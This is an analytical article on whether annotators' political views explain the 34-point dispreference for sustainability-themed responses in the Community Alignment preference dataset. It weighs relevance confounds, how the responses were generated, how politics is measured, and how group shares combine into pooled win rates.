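# Whether annotators' politics explains the patterns in human preference data

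## Preference data and the question of what its patterns mean

Preference data are records of people's choices between a language model's responses to the same prompt. Developers use them to train chatbots to give the kind of answer people choose. The people choosing, called annotators, may be paid workers or visitors to a public website. Over thousands of comparisons, their choices show consistent preferences, such as for bulleted lists over paragraphs.

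Some of these patterns are hard to interpret. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Community Alignment, a large dataset, responses that emphasise environmental sustainability win 34 percentage points less often than others, after controlling for length. Yet about three quarters of the annotators who state a political position place themselves at the centre or on the left, where one would expect more support for such responses. Either their politics is a poor guide to what they value in a chatbot, or their choices reflect something other than values.

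### From a choice to a trained model

Suppose an annotator asks a chatbot to plan a cheap weekend in Lisbon. Response A lists three hostels, a tram pass and a museum with free entry on Sundays. Response B recommends a hotel with an environmental certificate, a vegetarian restaurant and the train instead of the plane. The annotator picks A, and the dataset records the prompt, the two responses and a label marking A as the winner. This record doesn't show why A won. The annotator may dislike environmental advice, may have noticed that B ignored the word "cheap", may like lists, or may have clicked on whichever answer came first.

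The label also contains less information than it appears to. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that the chosen response is often better than the alternatives shown without being correct. Collectors sometimes ask how strongly the annotator prefers that response, but they commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training.

The next stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps. First, annotators rank responses. Second, where several people judged the same responses, the developer combines their rankings, for example by majority vote. Third, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that scores any response. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. Some newer methods, such as direct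 preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the annotators' choices.

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. It supposes that a response to prompt *x* has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of an annotator preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

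$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,A) - r(x,B)]}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so, as *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) notes, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged.

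The formula doesn't represent the reason for a choice. If responses like B keep losing, the reward model can learn to give lower scores to whatever sets them apart, including the word "sustainable", even if that word didn't influence the annotators. The usual version also fits a single *r* to all annotators, which averages together people with opposite tastes.

### The datasets

Four public collections recur in research on this question, and they differ mainly in who wrote the prompts and where the responses came from.

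- HH-RLHF comes from Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had mostly US crowdworkers write messages to a model and pick the more helpful of two responses (or, in a separate part, the more harmful one), and roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data.
- PRISM is the work of Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, who had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries between them, talk to 21 models on subjects of their own choosing and rate the responses.
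- Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, introduced, holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, partly on prompts the researchers prepared and partly on the annotators' own.
- LMArena began as a website that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, described: visitors type any prompt they like and vote between two anonymous models. By April 2025 it had gathered more than 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

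These datasets may not be typical of what the large developers use. Lambert observes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

### Where a pattern can enter

Movva and colleagues write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities. With *x* for the prompt, A and B for the responses and *y* for the label, it reads:

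$$P(x, A, B, y) = P(x) \cdot P(A, B \mid x) \cdot P(y \mid x, A, B)$$

The first factor is the prompt distribution, which is how often people ask for each kind of thing, such as cheap weekends in Lisbon or help with a eulogy. The second is the response distribution, which depends on the models and the instructions their operators give them. The third is the label distribution, which is the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B, given the prompt and both responses.

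A pattern in the finished data can come from any of the three. If no response ever mentioned sustainability, the data could not show what annotators think of it. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish measurable preferences, the features on which paired responses differ, from expressed preferences, the features that predict which response wins. Measurable preferences depend heavily on the response distribution. PRISM and Community Alignment both invited annotators to talk about something that reflects their values, but PRISM's pairs differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differ in topic and in the values they express. PRISM drew its responses independently from many models, whereas Community Alignment used a single model that wrote several at once and was told to make them represent diverse values.

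Annotators' values act mainly through the label distribution, which also reflects other things, such as the task instructions. The HH-RLHF workers who picked the more harmful response were following instructions, so their labels don't show that they preferred harm. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, told their annotators to go only by their own opinions.

When annotators write their own prompts, their values also affect the first factor. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions, get responses full of jargon, and like jargon more than lay users do. The pooled data would show a preference for jargon, but not how a lay reader would have judged the same response. The same could happen with sustainability. People who care about the climate may ask about it more, so green content would answer their questions but be a digression for others.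 A comparison of the two groups would then mix up what they value with what they asked.

There is some evidence that people's backgrounds affect what they ask. Kirk and colleagues sorted PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion predicted the topic. After allowing for the type of conversation, 11% of the coefficients were significant at a level that about 1% would reach by chance. Black participants, for example, raised climate change less often than White participants did. Political leaning was not among the variables, so the study did not test whether it also predicts topic. The same study found groups of nearly identical prompts from quite different people. One group, asking whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Ratings still differed from person to person, so differences in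 prompts do not fully explain differences in ratings.

In multi-turn conversations, the annotator influences even the second factor. PRISM drew all later responses from the model that a participant rated highest in the first turn, so this early choice affected which responses the participant could choose from afterwards.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this entanglement can matter by simulating two kinds of annotator on HH-RLHF texts, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. When each annotator saw only prompts of the matching kind, all three reward models predicted just under 55% of choices correctly on the other kind of prompt, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy rose as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mixed the prompts. They prefer to fix the problem by assigning prompts and responses to annotators at random, which breaks the link between what annotators want and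 what they see.

### Rival explanations and what each predicts

A dispreference is a systematic tendency, whatever its cause, for responses with a given feature to lose over many comparisons. According to the political explanation, the annotators' political values cause the dispreference. An artefact is a pattern that comes from how the prompts, responses or labels were collected, and it would appear whatever the annotators' values. An especially important artefact here is the relevance confound, in which a feature loses because it appears mostly in responses that stray from the request. In the Lisbon example, B would lose because it did not account for the budget, and even a committed environmentalist short of money would reject it. Movva and colleagues favour this explanation of the sustainability result.

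The label may also reflect no stable preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard method assumes that each person has a preference about the responses and that the task captures it. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they often form one on the spot from whatever catches their eye. Preferences made up this way could produce a loss of 34 points if many people relied on the same surface cue, but haphazard clicking alone could not, because it pulls every win rate towards 50%.

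These explanations predict different results when some part of the data collection changes. The table lists what each predicts for a dispreference for sustainability content.

| Explanation | Left- and right-leaning annotators judge the same pairs | The prompt asks about sustainability | The responses match in relevance and layout, and only one mentions sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political values | The loss is larger on the right | The loss persists among those who hold the view | The loss persists |
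| Relevance confound | The loss is about equal | The loss shrinks or turns into a gain | The loss largely disappears |
| Artefact of another feature, such as layout | The loss is about equal | The loss persists if the same layout still comes with the topic | The loss largely disappears |
| No stable preference | No reliable difference, and the same person may choose differently on a second viewing | The loss is erratic | The result shifts with order and wording |

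Equal losses on the left and the right in the first column would count against politics as the explanation but not against values in general, since people of every party may dislike being lectured when they ask for a hostel recommendation. If the groups differed, politics might still account for only a small part of the loss, because left-leaning annotators might reject such responses only slightly less often than right-leaning ones while both rejected them heavily. The explanations can also be true together, in which case it is more useful to ask how much of the dispreference each one accounts for.

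Real data can be used to hold one part of the process fixed while another varies. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, did this with 1.26 million LMArena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. LMArena also lets voters mark both responses as bad. For the same pair of models, the share of such votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024, and it also rose within individual voters. Because the models stayed the same, the change had to come from the voters, their prompts or the platform. The rise remained after controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts and for changes to the interface. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes did not change, so the voters had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. The study is not about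 politics, but it shows how to distinguish a change in the judges from a change in what they judge.

### Why the diagnosis matters

A developer who finds an unwelcome dispreference can recruit different annotators, model the disagreement among the existing ones, or collect the data differently. The right choice depends on the cause. Ghafouri and colleagues say that methods that represent or personalise for differences make sense where people hold different values, but that a faulty instrument needs repair. Answers that don't reflect a preference should count for less in training, or not at all.

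Getting the cause of a pattern wrong is expensive. Lambert gives about $500,000 as an example of a smaller contract for preference data, and changing who does the labelling is hard even with money. Zhang and colleagues ran a second wave of collection to correct the demographic skew of the first, and still had to give up on balancing their subsets by education. If sustainability loses because it is off-topic, changing the annotators would make very little difference, because the new ones would also want the cheap hostel. If the cause is political, no amount of editing the responses would remove the pattern.

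If the cause is political, Coyne shows that whether it is a fault depends on what the annotators are for. If they are there to extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, a political slant that the designers do not share is an error. If they are there as evidence of what a community thinks, the pool should mirror that community, and disagreement among its members is part of the finding. Coyne also considers that annotators may have some authority of their own as representatives of the public, which would make a lopsided pool a problem of legitimacy as well as accuracy.

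Leaving an artefact uncorrected can also do harm. A reward model that has learned to penalise sustainability in travel plans may do the same when somebody asks how to cut a household's emissions. Movva and colleagues warn developers about this kind of carry-over.

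## The dislike of sustainability content in the Community Alignment dataset

Movva and colleagues found the sustainability effect without starting from a hypothesis. Their method draws up its own list of properties and then checks which ones correlate with annotators' choices, whereas researchers who study preference data usually choose a property in advance, such as politeness or humour, and test whether annotators like it. Movva and colleagues ran the method on seven datasets. On Community Alignment, the strongest result about the subject matter of a response, as opposed to its layout or directness, was the 34-point loss for sustainability.

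### From pairs of responses to named features

Movva and colleagues start with an embedding of each response, which is a list of numbers (here 1,536) that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For every pair, they subtract the embedding of response B from that of response A. This largely cancels out whatever the two responses have in common, such as being about Lisbon. The remaining numbers describe how the responses differ, but a person can't interpret them because none has a clear meaning of its own.

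To make the difference readable, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses the 1,536 numbers into 32 and then reconstructs the original list from those as closely as it can. On average, only about four of the 32 can be nonzero for a pair. Under this restriction, the reconstruction is most accurate if each of the 32 stands for a kind of difference that recurs across pairs. These 32 are the features. A positive value means that response A shows more of the feature, a negative value means that response B does, and zero means that the pair doesn't differ in this respect. The network is trained without information about which response won, so annotators' preferences don't affect which features it finds.

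Using 32 features is a compromise. With 128, Community Alignment yields 72 distinct features instead of 24, but a larger share of the list is redundant or hard to describe, and predictions across the seven datasets don't improve. A finer list might have split sustainability into, say, recommendations of green products and appeals to the reader's conscience, which annotators could judge differently.

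Next, GPT-5 names each feature. It reads five pairs from the top 5% of the feature's values and writes a short description of what sets the two responses apart. It does this five times with different pairs, and the description with the highest fidelity becomes the feature's name. To measure fidelity, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better: +1 for A, −1 for B, 0 for neither. Fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's actual values. Movva and colleagues discarded features whose correlation could be due to chance, which left 31 of the 32 on Community Alignment. The threshold is low, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass with 300 pairs. The average over all features and datasets was 0.33, so a name such as "emphasizes sustainability & eco-friendly options" is a rough guide to what the feature measures.

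Only now do the annotators' choices come in. For each feature separately, a logistic regression predicts whether A won from two things: which response has the feature, and the difference in word count, ℓ. The second is there because annotators often favour longer answers. The change in win rate is then

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\sigma(\alpha + \beta + \gamma \ell) - \sigma(\alpha + \gamma \ell)\right]$$

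where σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and the regression fits α, β and γ to the data. The first term is A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature, and the second is its chance when B has more. Pairs in which the feature is zero don't count.

A change of −34 points means that annotators choose the response that emphasises sustainability about 33% of the time and the other response about 67% of the time, not that the win rate falls from 50% to 16%. Movva and colleagues shuffle which response goes first, so a response with the feature wins about equally often as A and as B. The two terms of the formula, which differ by 34 points, therefore add up to roughly 100%.

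The formula also ignores how strongly a response shows the feature, so a passing mention of recycled paper can count as much as a lecture on carbon. But the feature's name comes from the most extreme pairs, so it probably describes them better than it describes the average pair behind the 34 points.

### How well the features hold up

Movva and colleagues tested whether such a short list of features captures what drives the choices. They measured the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly drawn win than to a randomly drawn loss, which is 0.5 for guessing. On Community Alignment, the features reach 0.687 and a reward model trained on the full texts reaches 0.769, so the features achieve about 70% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project also judged the ten strongest features and found all ten clear and nine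 helpful.

Another check used the written explanations that some annotators gave for their choices. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in the same pair of responses. In 60.4% of cases, at least one active feature matched something the annotator had mentioned, compared with 33.3% for features drawn at random from the inactive ones. So the features are often things that people notice. But the comparison ignored whether the annotator liked or disliked the feature. Praise for a response's sustainability content would have counted as a match just as a complaint would, so the check provides little evidence about why responses with such content lose.

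The finding also rests on this one method. Movva and colleagues ran an older method, Inverse Constitutional AI, on the same data. It uses a language model to propose principles that would explain individual choices, then groups and ranks them. It tended to miss the sustainability effect and produced broader principles, such as a preference for direct, specific answers. The older method may be too coarse to detect the effect, or the effect may be one instance of that broader preference.

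### The loss and the examples behind it

The sustainability feature is active in 13% of the pairs. Only two features lose by more, and both concern layout: paragraphs in place of lists (−48 points) and drafts written as continuous prose without an outline or letter template (−35).

Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators are unconcerned about the environment, because a large share of them are centrist or left-leaning and because sustainability had nothing to do with the request in the pairs the researchers read. The first reason counts against a political explanation only to the extent that political labels predict what people want from a chatbot. The paper also reports that the effect varies with annotators' politics, but it doesn't give the size of the difference.

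In the first of the paper's three examples, a user asks for stylish and elegant outfits for a formal event. The winning response suggests a black tuxedo with a crisp white shirt and a bow tie. The losing response begins with the claim that sustainability should come first in fashion, even on formal occasions, and recommends renting or buying second-hand. In the second example, a beginner asks for help building a website from scratch. The winning response advises working out what the site is for and who will visit it. The losing response starts with the environmental impact of being online and recommends a hosting company that runs on renewable energy. An environmentalist who had never built a website would probably also choose the winning response.

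Irrelevance explains the third example less well. The prompt asks for the main factors behind the growth of remote work. One response names well-being and work-life balance, and the other names environmental concerns and the emissions saved by not commuting. Both answer the question, but the annotator preferred the first. The annotator may reasonably have thought that few employers allow remote work for the sake of the climate. In that case, the environmental response lost because it was less convincing, not because it was irrelevant or because the annotator disliked environmentalism.

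Movva and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and do not report how many of the sustainability pairs are off topic. Their explanation is a judgement from reading the data, and they word it cautiously.

In one case in the paper, a response about a historic restaurant in Barcelona mentioned that the kitchen uses organic, locally sourced ingredients for its paella. The annotator preferred this response and gave the local and sustainable ingredients as a reason. Here the sustainability detail was part of a concrete recommendation and did not replace one. A single case is weak evidence, but this one also fits the view that annotators objected to sustainability content when it replaced the answer they wanted, and had nothing against the subject itself.

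### Why a question about websites got an answer about the climate

The responses in Community Alignment are unusual by design. Zhang and colleagues had found that language models by default give answers with much the same values, so annotators with other values have no answer to choose that reflects them. They therefore used a method called negatively correlated sampling, in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the responses together and deliberately gave them different values. They also told the model to avoid opening phrases that announce a point of view and to make each response understandable without the others.

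For a question about abortion or child-rearing, this produces real alternatives. But people have no well-known clash of values over how to build a first website, and the model still has to write three responses that differ in their values. It can do so by giving each response a theme, such as thrift, community or the environment. The model did the same in a sample that Zhang and colleagues print. In response to the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", it wrote one reply that steers the user back to the task, one that recommends self-care and meditation, and one that praises spontaneity.

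The ban on announcing a point of view probably increases the dislike. If a response began "from an environmental perspective", annotators could at least see it as one option among several. Without such a phrase, the response about formal wear reads as if the assistant had decided on its own that the user ought to care about sustainability first.

Few of the prompts were likely to be about sustainability itself. Annotators began with prompts from a prepared set of 1,146, which covered writing, general knowledge, recommendations, life advice, planning and curiosity about AI. The same Llama model had drafted them and had been instructed to avoid politics, human rights, physical and mental health and several other sensitive areas. The environment was not excluded, but climate policy would fall under politics. Zhang and colleagues had the model add details to drafts that were too vague, so a request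 for a company culture statement might become one for a chain of luxury hair salons. A themed response can miss a specific request more easily than a vague one.

Annotators wrote their own prompts afterwards, and the instructions for these listed politics as a possible subject. Some of these conversations must have been about the environment. The 34 points are an average over both kinds of prompt.

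Zhang and colleagues told annotators to go by personal opinion and listed annotators' values among the criteria, so annotators were free to vote for or against environmentalism. But before the main collection, annotators took attention tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. In one test, the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, and the other responses offered a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Zhang and colleagues removed people who failed two or more of these tests. The remaining annotators could recognise an off-topic response, and may have concluded that choosing one was a mistake.

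### The advantage of the plain response

In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three themed responses and a fourth that the model wrote with the instruction to be brief but answer fully. If people tend to choose this plain response, they will choose the themed ones less often, even when nobody dislikes the themes.

In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, Zhang and colleagues offered a plain response from the same model alongside three selected for the values they expressed. People chose the plain response 61% of the time in the United States, about half the time in Italy and France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. An even split would have been 25%. The researchers generally classed the plain response as secular or as favouring self-expression, a set of values that includes protecting the environment, so conservatism does not explain its popularity.

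These figures give a rough estimate of how much any theme would lose in Community Alignment if its annotators chose as the survey respondents did. At the American rate, the three themed responses share the remaining 39%, or 13% each. If every winner is paired with each of the three responses it beat, a themed response would win about 31% of its pairs, a change in win rate of −38 points. At the Indian rate the change is −9 points. But the plain response appears only in the first turn, which makes up about two fifths of the comparisons. Over whole conversations the loss would therefore shrink to between 4 and 13 points, which is enough to matter but well short of 34.

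### How other features fared

If annotators reject sustainability because of their politics, they should be more favourable to themes without a political side. The Community Alignment feature list allows this comparison. Movva and colleagues word several features as negations, such as not emphasising technological solutions (+19). The table states these features positively, so their signs are reversed.

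| What the response does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly with concrete, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
| Promotes traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | +17 | 20% |
| Recommends minimalist, budget-friendly, traditional choices | 0 | 14% |
| Brings in social justice, environmental or AI themes | −5 | 10% |
| Emphasises tradition, history or cultural heritage | −6 | 13% |
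| Focuses on luxury and exclusivity | −10 | 10% |
| Criticises society or its systems, where the other response is optimistic | −12 | 10% |
| Emphasises technological solutions | −19 | 11% |
| Emphasises community or social ties | −20 | 17% |
| Offers cultural or spiritual reflections, not practical details | −25 | 27% |
| Emphasises sustainability and eco-friendly options | −34 | 13% |

Technology, community and luxury have no obvious place on the left or the right, but annotators disfavor responses that focus on them, as well as those that focus on the arts (−5), education (−6) and relaxation and well-being (−10). It is hard to think of a political outlook that would lead someone to dislike all of these. The relevance confound easily explains these losses, because a response that dwells on any theme has less room for what the user asked. It also fits the largest gain, whose full description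 includes not reframing the request as an ethical, philosophical or systemic critique. The losing responses about websites and formal wear came very close to that kind of reframing.

The results for themes with a political side don't fit a consistent political preference. Cultural and spiritual reflections lose 25 points, although religious conservatives might welcome some of them. Responses that bring in social justice, the environment or AI lose only 5 points, far less than sustainability alone. That feature combines several topics, so it is limited evidence, but a general hostility to progressive causes should have produced a larger loss.

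Relevance is a weaker explanation for the 17-point gain for traditional, cautious choices, because cautious advice is no more relevant than bold advice. The neighbouring features suggest that caution matters more than tradition. Careful step-by-step preparation gains 13 points and off-the-beaten-path recommendations lose 7, while heritage and history lose slightly and frugal traditional choices make no difference. The gain may therefore not reflect a conservative pool of annotators, even though it fits with the loss for sustainability and political scientists count respect for authority as a traditional value. People who want advice may simply prefer the safe option. That would still be a preference about content, so relevance doesn't explain everything in these labels.

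Relevance also doesn't explain why the sustainability effect is so large. The losses for luxury, well-being, education and the arts are about what the plain response's advantage alone would produce. Sustainability loses at least 20 points more than that. It may be further from the subject than other themes when the model brings it in, or it may come with more moral pressure. The response about formal wear, unlike a recommendation of a luxury hotel, tells the user what should matter. Some annotators may also dislike environmental content as such. The table can't separate these possibilities, because it doesn't record how relevant each response was.

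### Correlations without the prompt

Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure their features cause annotators' choices. They estimate each change in win rate from a regression with one feature and length, so it includes the effect of anything else that tends to occur with the feature. If responses about sustainability are also less practical, the 34 points include part of the penalty for being impractical. The researchers also put the ten strongest features of Community Alignment into a single regression, and at least nine remained significant. Sustainability is almost certainly among the ten, so the other nine probably don't explain all of its loss. The paper doesn't give the coefficients from this regression, so readers can't tell how much of the 34 points would remain.

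The other gap is that the method takes its features from the responses and ignores the prompt. It treats a paragraph on renewable energy the same whether the user asked about renewable energy or a tuxedo, and the relevance confound depends on that difference. Movva and colleagues left the prompt out because including it barely improved the predictions. On Community Alignment, it raised the score of an embedding-based model from 0.711 to 0.715. They suggest that a response often reveals what the user asked.

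Relevance may still matter despite the small improvement. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the prompt can affect which one annotators prefer only in combination with what the responses contain. When Movva and colleagues added terms for such combinations, the score on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, though the average gain across datasets was below 0.01. If users asked about the environment in only a small share of the pairs, even a complete reversal of the effect in those pairs would hardly change the score for the whole dataset.

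The 34-point figure also covers only the English part of Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues removed conversations in other languages so that they and the outside researchers could read the results. When the dataset held about 192,000 comparisons, 63% were not in English. The figure therefore mainly describes annotators in the United States and those in India who worked in English. It is unknown whether French, Italian or Brazilian annotators reject sustainability content as often.

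Researchers could directly test whether sustainability content loses because it is irrelevant to the prompt, without recruiting new annotators. Community Alignment includes the prompts, so they could sort the sustainability pairs by whether the user had raised the subject and compute the change in win rate for each group. If the win rate still fell where users had asked about the environment, irrelevance could not be the main cause.

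## Measuring a pool's political make-up and what it can explain

Researchers can judge relevance by reading prompts and responses, but to judge a political explanation they need to know something about the annotators. Movva and colleagues base much of their doubt about politics on their report that 75% of the Community Alignment annotators identify as centrist or left-leaning. How much this figure counts against a political explanation depends on what the question measured and whom the figure leaves out. It also depends on how strongly annotators feel, because a minority with strong feelings can move an average a long way.

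### Asking people about their politics

The usual question asks people to place themselves on a scale from left to right. Zhang and colleagues offered five positions, from very left-leaning to very right-leaning, plus "prefer not to say" and "I don't think of myself in this way". The question is short and works in any country. But each person has to summarise many opinions in one answer, and two people who choose the same position may have summarised different ones.

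The middle of the scale is the hardest part to interpret because it can include people with moderate views, people whose strong views pull in opposite directions, and people who have never thought about the issues. *A Political Spectrograph* (2025), a study of ideology in the United States, found a large spike of independents at exactly zero among respondents from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. The spike was missing among volunteers and among workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. The share of "centrists" in a pool may therefore depend partly on how familiar respondents are with such questions.

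People's answers about their ideology can also change within a single sitting. *Data-Driven Modeling of U.S. Ideological Dynamics* (2025) collected responses from 804 people on the same platforms and recorded their ideology at the start and the end. It treated a shift of more than 20 points as a warning sign of carelessness. A mismatch between ideology and party counted double, for example when a strong Democrat chose a position more than 20 points to the right of centre. Community Alignment has only one political question, so it does not allow this kind of check.

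Party identification, the second common measure, depends on how the question is worded. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) recruited Americans on Prolific to fixed quotas and ended up with 31% Democrats, 43% independents and 26% Republicans. Respondents then answered a question about whether they generally lean towards a party, even if they occasionally vote for another. The Democratic share rose because independents who lean Democratic now counted as Democrats. Parties also differ between countries, so a five-country dataset can use this measure only if each country gets its own list of parties.

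A third approach is to ask about particular policies. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a work on using crowds to detect misinformation, asked 200 American workers on Mechanical Turk about a wall along the southern border and more environmental regulation to combat climate change. They opposed the wall by 53% to 40% and favoured the regulation by 85% to 9%. A single left-right scale can't represent both results, since the same people were divided on the wall but mostly agreed on regulation. The regulation question is more useful for a dispute about sustainability, and Zhang and colleagues did not report asking anything like it.

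The word "left" also means different things in different countries. *Affordances and Design Principles of The Political Left and Right* (2024), a Finnish study of 13 people from five parties, placed its participants on two axes, one for economic left and right and one for conservative and liberal values. Two axes can represent someone who wants both higher taxes on the rich and a traditional family life. American usage tends to combine the two axes. In India, "the left" often means the communist parties, while much of the contest between the largest parties is about religion and national identity. An Indian annotator may therefore choose the centre to avoid a label that an American with similar views would accept.

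### Guessing politics from text

If nobody asked annotators about their politics, a researcher could try to infer it from what they wrote. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. They had GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, guess people's party from their writing. The test covered 3,511 users of a debating website who called themselves Democrats or Republicans, and about 2,000 Reddit users whose party the researchers deduced from their popularity in a partisan forum.

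From a single text, the model did only a little better than chance, scoring 0.65 on the debating site and 0.62 on Reddit, where guessing gets 0.5. When Lee and colleagues combined the model's most confident guesses, the score for Reddit users reached 0.80, even on texts that weren't about politics. Texts about religion, science and health revealed more about the writer's politics than texts about sport, music, fashion or films. Newer models would probably do better, but a request for an outfit or a film recommendation contains little evidence of the user's politics. The test was also easy because it left out centrists and people with no affiliation, who make up more than half of the Community Alignment pool.

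Errors of this kind hide real differences. Suppose that two groups are equally large and that the method labels a fraction *a* of each correctly. Each labelled group then contains some members of the other, and the gap between them shrinks:

$$\text{observed gap} = (2a - 1) \times \text{true gap}$$

If the left and the right truly differed by 20 points in how they treat sustainability, a method that is right 65% of the time would show a gap of 6 points, and one that is right 80% of the time would show a gap of 12.

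Inferring politics from annotators' own prompts creates a worse problem. Someone who asks about solar panels is likely to be classified as left-wing, and is also likely to choose a response about solar panels. The inferred groups would then differ on sustainability partly because the method used interest in sustainability to form them.

### What the datasets record, and who does crowd work

Community Alignment is the only one of the four collections with published political shares. Zhang and colleagues gave the labelling company targets for age, gender, education and ethnicity, but not for political orientation, which they recorded only for measurement. PRISM links every rating to a person and comes with a detailed survey, but Kirk and colleagues' analysis of topics did not include political leaning. HH-RLHF does not link its comparisons to the 115 people who made them, so even a perfect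 survey of those workers would not show who chose what. LMArena has no political profile of its voters.

For most preference data, the only guide to annotators' politics is what researchers know about crowd workers in general. The most recent samples lean towards the Democrats unless researchers take steps to prevent it. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) had 124 crowd workers label news with the help of a language model. Of these, 55% were Democrats, 24% independents and 17% Republicans. The study calls this fairly balanced, although Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than three to one. The workers in *In Crowd Veritas* were 46% Democrats, 23% independents and 28% Republicans, and about twice as many called themselves liberal (33%) as conservative (16%).

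Larger studies often recruit for political balance. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) drew about 5,000 Americans from Prolific, in roughly equal numbers of conservatives, moderates and liberals, and 3,868 remained after attention checks. Although recruitment was balanced by ideology, the remaining sample still had larger shares of Democrats and Republicans, and a smaller share of independents, than American adults as a whole. It was also more educated.

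These figures can't replace a survey of the annotators themselves. Two of the samples are small, and the make-up of the others reflects the researchers' quotas. Community Alignment recruited its annotators through another channel, a data-labelling platform that paid between $28 and $90 an hour depending on country and education. Still, the samples make it unlikely that an American crowd recruited without quotas would be heavily conservative.

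### Where the 75% comes from

The table gives the political make-up of Community Alignment's annotators in percent. It combines the "very" and "somewhat" categories on each side. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Country | Left | Centre | Right | Prefer not to say | Don't think of themselves this way | Centre or left, of all annotators | Centre or left, of those who state a position |
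|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 36.3 | 15.9 | 20.1 | 12.1 | 15.6 | 52.2 | 72.2 |
| France | 25.5 | 16.4 | 16.0 | 12.5 | 29.5 | 41.9 | 72.4 |
| India | 18.3 | 26.8 | 17.6 | 10.8 | 26.6 | 45.1 | 71.9 |
| Italy | 27.3 | 14.9 | 8.9 | 18.3 | 30.7 | 42.2 | 82.6 |
| United States | 32.8 | 24.6 | 16.8 | 7.9 | 18.0 | 57.4 | 77.4 |

In no country do centrists and left-leaning people make up 75% of all annotators, including those who stated no position. The country counts that Zhang and colleagues list add up to 3,196 people, fewer than the final 3,603, so they probably predate the second wave of collection. When the countries are weighted by these counts, centrists and left-leaning people make up 48% of all annotators and 75% of those who stated a position. The 75% figure in Movva and colleagues' paper therefore holds only if one leaves out the 35% of annotators who stated no position.

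Leaving out the people who declined to place themselves means assuming that they would divide like the rest. If all of them were privately on the right, the centre and left would make up 48% of the pool, and if none were, 84%. The two ways of declining probably attract different people. Someone who prefers not to say may have a position they want to keep private, perhaps because they expect the researchers to dislike it. Someone who doesn't think in these terms may have opinions that don't fit the scale, or few political opinions at all. The second answer is more common in every country, which makes it less likely that many of these people are privately on the right, but doesn't rule it out.

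The figure also has to fit the data that Movva and colleagues analysed, which is a smaller set than the table describes. They used the datasets as of May 2025. The first wave of Community Alignment ended on 5 May 2025 and the second ran from 19 September to 7 October, so the table includes people who were not in their data. They also kept only the English text, which came mostly from the United States and India. This changes the figure little, because centrists and left-leaning people make up 77% of those who state a position in the United States and 72% in India. Any mixture of the two is close to 75%, provided that Indians who worked in English resemble those who worked in Hindi.

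The mixture does change the make-up of the 75%. In the United States the left outnumbers the centre, but in India the centre is much larger than the left. Being a centrist is weaker evidence of sympathy for environmental causes than being on the left, and in India it may be very weak evidence.

### How much a minority can move the average

A pool's overall preference is the average of its groups' preferences, weighted by their size. If group *g* supplies a share *s* of the comparisons and has its own change in win rate Δ, then

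$$\Delta_{\text{pool}} = \sum_g s_g \, \Delta_g$$

The formula is exact for plain win rates when the order of the two responses is random. It is a close approximation here, where the regression also adjusts for length.

The right-leaning quarter of annotators could not alone have produced the pool's whole change in win rate of −34 points. Even if they had rejected sustainability every time, a change of −100 points, they would have contributed 0.25 × −100, or −25 points. The other three quarters would have to supply the remaining −9, which requires an average of −12 among them. If right-leaning annotators rejected sustainability less often, the others would have to contribute more. For example, if they rejected it four times in five, the others would need an average of −25.

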